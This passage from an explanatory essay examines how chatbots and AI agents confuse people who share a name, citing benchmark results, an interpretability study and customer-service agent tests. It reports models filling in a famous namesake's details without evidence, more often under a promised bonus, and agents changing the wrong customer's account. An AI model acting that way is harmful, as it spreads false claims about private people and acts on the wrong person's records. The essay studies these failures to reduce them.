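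One question was when "Senator Grundy" served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838 and Joseph Grundy from 1929 to 1930. A small Llama 2 model replied that Senator Grundy had served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

| Model | Complete answers | Merged answers | Complete, after two worked examples | Merged, after two worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
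| GPT-4 | 38.9% | 21.0% | 58.6% | 12.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.8% | 18.9% | 43.5% | 18.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.0% | 20.2% | 10.1% | 18.6% |

GPT-4 did much better with two worked examples in the prompt, but it still merged facts in about one in eight answers. These models had been given the right documents, so a failed search did not cause the errors.

In *Who's Who*, Pham, Ngo and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison with a single document. Their dataset, WhoQA, has 5,152 questions. For example, "What is George Washington's occupation?" comes with documents about the president, an inventor and a jazz trombonist, and an answer counted as correct only if it covered all three.

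| Model | One document at a time | All documents together | All documents, with a warning and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.8% | 83.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 97.9% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 95.9% | 28.2% | 66.8% |

The models could read each document well enough but had difficulty distinguishing several people with the same name. Qwen often described one person and left out the rest, which would leave a user unaware that anyone else had the name.

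GPT-3.5 scored low partly because Pham and colleagues counted declining to answer as a failure, since the documents contained all the answers. In a sample of questions on which it had missed every answer, it had declined to answer 99 percent of the time, often pointing out that several people shared the name and asking which one the user meant. In a real conversation about an accusation of bribery, asking would often be the best response.

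*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAMDocs, a test dataset that adds false documents. A question about when Michael Jordan was born might come with one page about the basketball player (1963), one about a professor (1956) and one that gives the false date 1998. The model should report the first two dates and leave out the third. With the usual methods, the best result came from Llama 3.3 70B, which got 32.6 percent of answers exactly right.

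Wang and colleagues had a separate copy of the model read each document and answer from that document alone. The copies then compared their answers over several rounds, and a final step combined the answers that held up. On AmbigDocs, this method beat earlier ones by up to 11.4 percentage points. It resembles the table of sources for the two David Mayers because each fact starts out attached to one document.

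The method did less well when one answer had many more supporting documents than another. This is usually the case for a private person who shares a celebrity's name, since nearly every search result will be about the celebrity.

None of the models in these three tests is newer than 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of chatbots in late 2026. The tests are more useful for showing which mistakes to look for.

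### Why a famous name makes it harder to say "I don't know"

A language model has difficulty declining to answer for lack of evidence when it recognises the name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced some of the internal activity of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the activity leading the model to say it can't answer was on by default, and that a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppressed it. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin didn't, but the model made up an answer about Batkin when the researchers artificially activated its response to familiar names.

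This can make a model confabulate when it recognises someone's name but has learned little else about them. It could also affect people who share a famous person's name. For example, a model would recognise the name of an accountant called Michael Jordan even if it had no information about him. The researchers did not test that case.

Wang and Song (2026) tested something similar in *When the Text Is Silent*. They wrote short texts about ordinary people who shared names with 995 public figures, then asked three models to label each person's occupation, age group and country using only the text. When the text contradicted the facts about the celebrity, all three models followed the text.

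When these facts were missing from the text, however, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation in 17.0 percent of cases, the age group in 14.9 percent and the country in 6.8 percent. Given a sentence about a Sheryl Crow who liked long walks and kept a vegetable garden, it labelled her an entertainer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never filled in the celebrity's details. When the prompt included a promise of a bonus for specific answers, Luna's rate for occupations rose to 29.3 percent.

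Of Luna's unsupported labels, 98.6 percent were true of the celebrity, so someone who checked them by looking up the name would have approved nearly all of them. A chatbot therefore has to check whom a source is about as well as whether it supports the claim.

In this test, Luna stopped filling in the celebrity's details when Wang and Song added a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure and was not that figure. But Luna's accuracy on gender, which the texts did indicate, fell from 85.9 to 77.7 percent. A general chatbot couldn't use the reminder for every question, because someone who asks about Sheryl Crow usually means the singer. It would fit requests such as a reference letter, where the user is probably writing about someone they know.

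### Whether chatbots ask

A chatbot can ask which David Mayer a user means only if something shows that there is more than one. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents, which are language models that can use software to carry out tasks. In one task, the user asked an agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and the records contained two under that name.

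Of 36 older agents, 6 acted without asking in more than half of their runs when the search listed both reservations, and 23 did when it showed one reservation and a count of two matches. The newest models tested, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, never acted without asking in either situation. But they did so in 93 to 100 percent of runs when the search returned only the first match and no sign of another.

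The newest models were therefore very careful when their tools showed that several people shared a name, but they could do almost nothing when the tools returned only one of those people. The same problem arises when a web search returns ten pages about the theatre historian and none about the piano teacher.

Zhao and colleagues also tested AI agents on customer service by adding a second customer with the same name and postal code to an existing set of tasks for an online shop. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 older agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

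The researchers then changed the search so that it returned no account until the user gave a matching street address. Agents could no longer change the wrong customer's account if the user knew the address and gave it truthfully. They completed 66.5 percent of tasks, about the same as when only one customer had the name. A chatbot answering questions about people has no such address to check, though a job or a town can help identify which person is meant.

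Asking helps only if the answer distinguishes between the candidates. The two newest models changed the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about it. Ten of those changes followed an answer that fitted both customers, and none followed an answer that identified one of them. For the two David Mayers, "the one in Ohio" would be a more useful answer than "the one who teaches", which wouldn't tell them apart.

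### Compared with a name block

This approach is much better for namesakes than a block. ChatGPT can handle CVs and class lists that include a Brian Hood normally, without anyone having to complain first, and users can still ask about the former mayor.

Searching also takes time, and questions can be annoying. A chatbot that asked "Which George Washington?" every time would soon lose its users. A company could have the chatbot ask only when the candidates are about equally likely or when the answer includes something damaging.

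The protected person faces a lower risk of a false statement, but some risk remains. How much the remaining risk matters depends partly on how often people ask about them. If careful checking reduced false accusations to one answer in 10,000, then 10,000 answers about that person would still include one false accusation on average.

| Person (invented numbers) | Questions a year | Expected false accusations a year |
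|---|---|---|
| Private person | 20 | 0.002 |
| Local politician | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| Television commentator | 200,000 | 20 |

The commentator would still face about 20 false accusations a year, while the private person could expect one every 500 years. The table probably understates the private person's risk, because it assumes the same error rate for everyone. A search finds much less about private people, so the chatbot more often has to detect that it has no evidence, and any pages the search does find are more likely to be about someone else.

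This approach suits Max Schrems's complaint about his birth date well. The chatbot could look for a reliable page that gives the date and, if there is none, report that it found none. A rare mistake about the date would do him little harm.

Holmen could reasonably want more, because a single reply accusing him of murder could do serious harm even if 9,999 others were accurate. Battle has a different reason to object, because the pages about the convicted man are presumably still online and every new search for Battle's name could mix the two biographies again.

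Both men could describe the exact statement they want stopped. Once they do, the company can add a claim filter for that statement and keep checking sources for everything else. A company would struggle to justify offering only a lower average error rate to someone who has reported a specific and serious falsehood, particularly if the chatbot then repeats the falsehood.

Better accuracy would not satisfy someone, perhaps including Guido Scorza, who wants a chatbot to say nothing about them at all.
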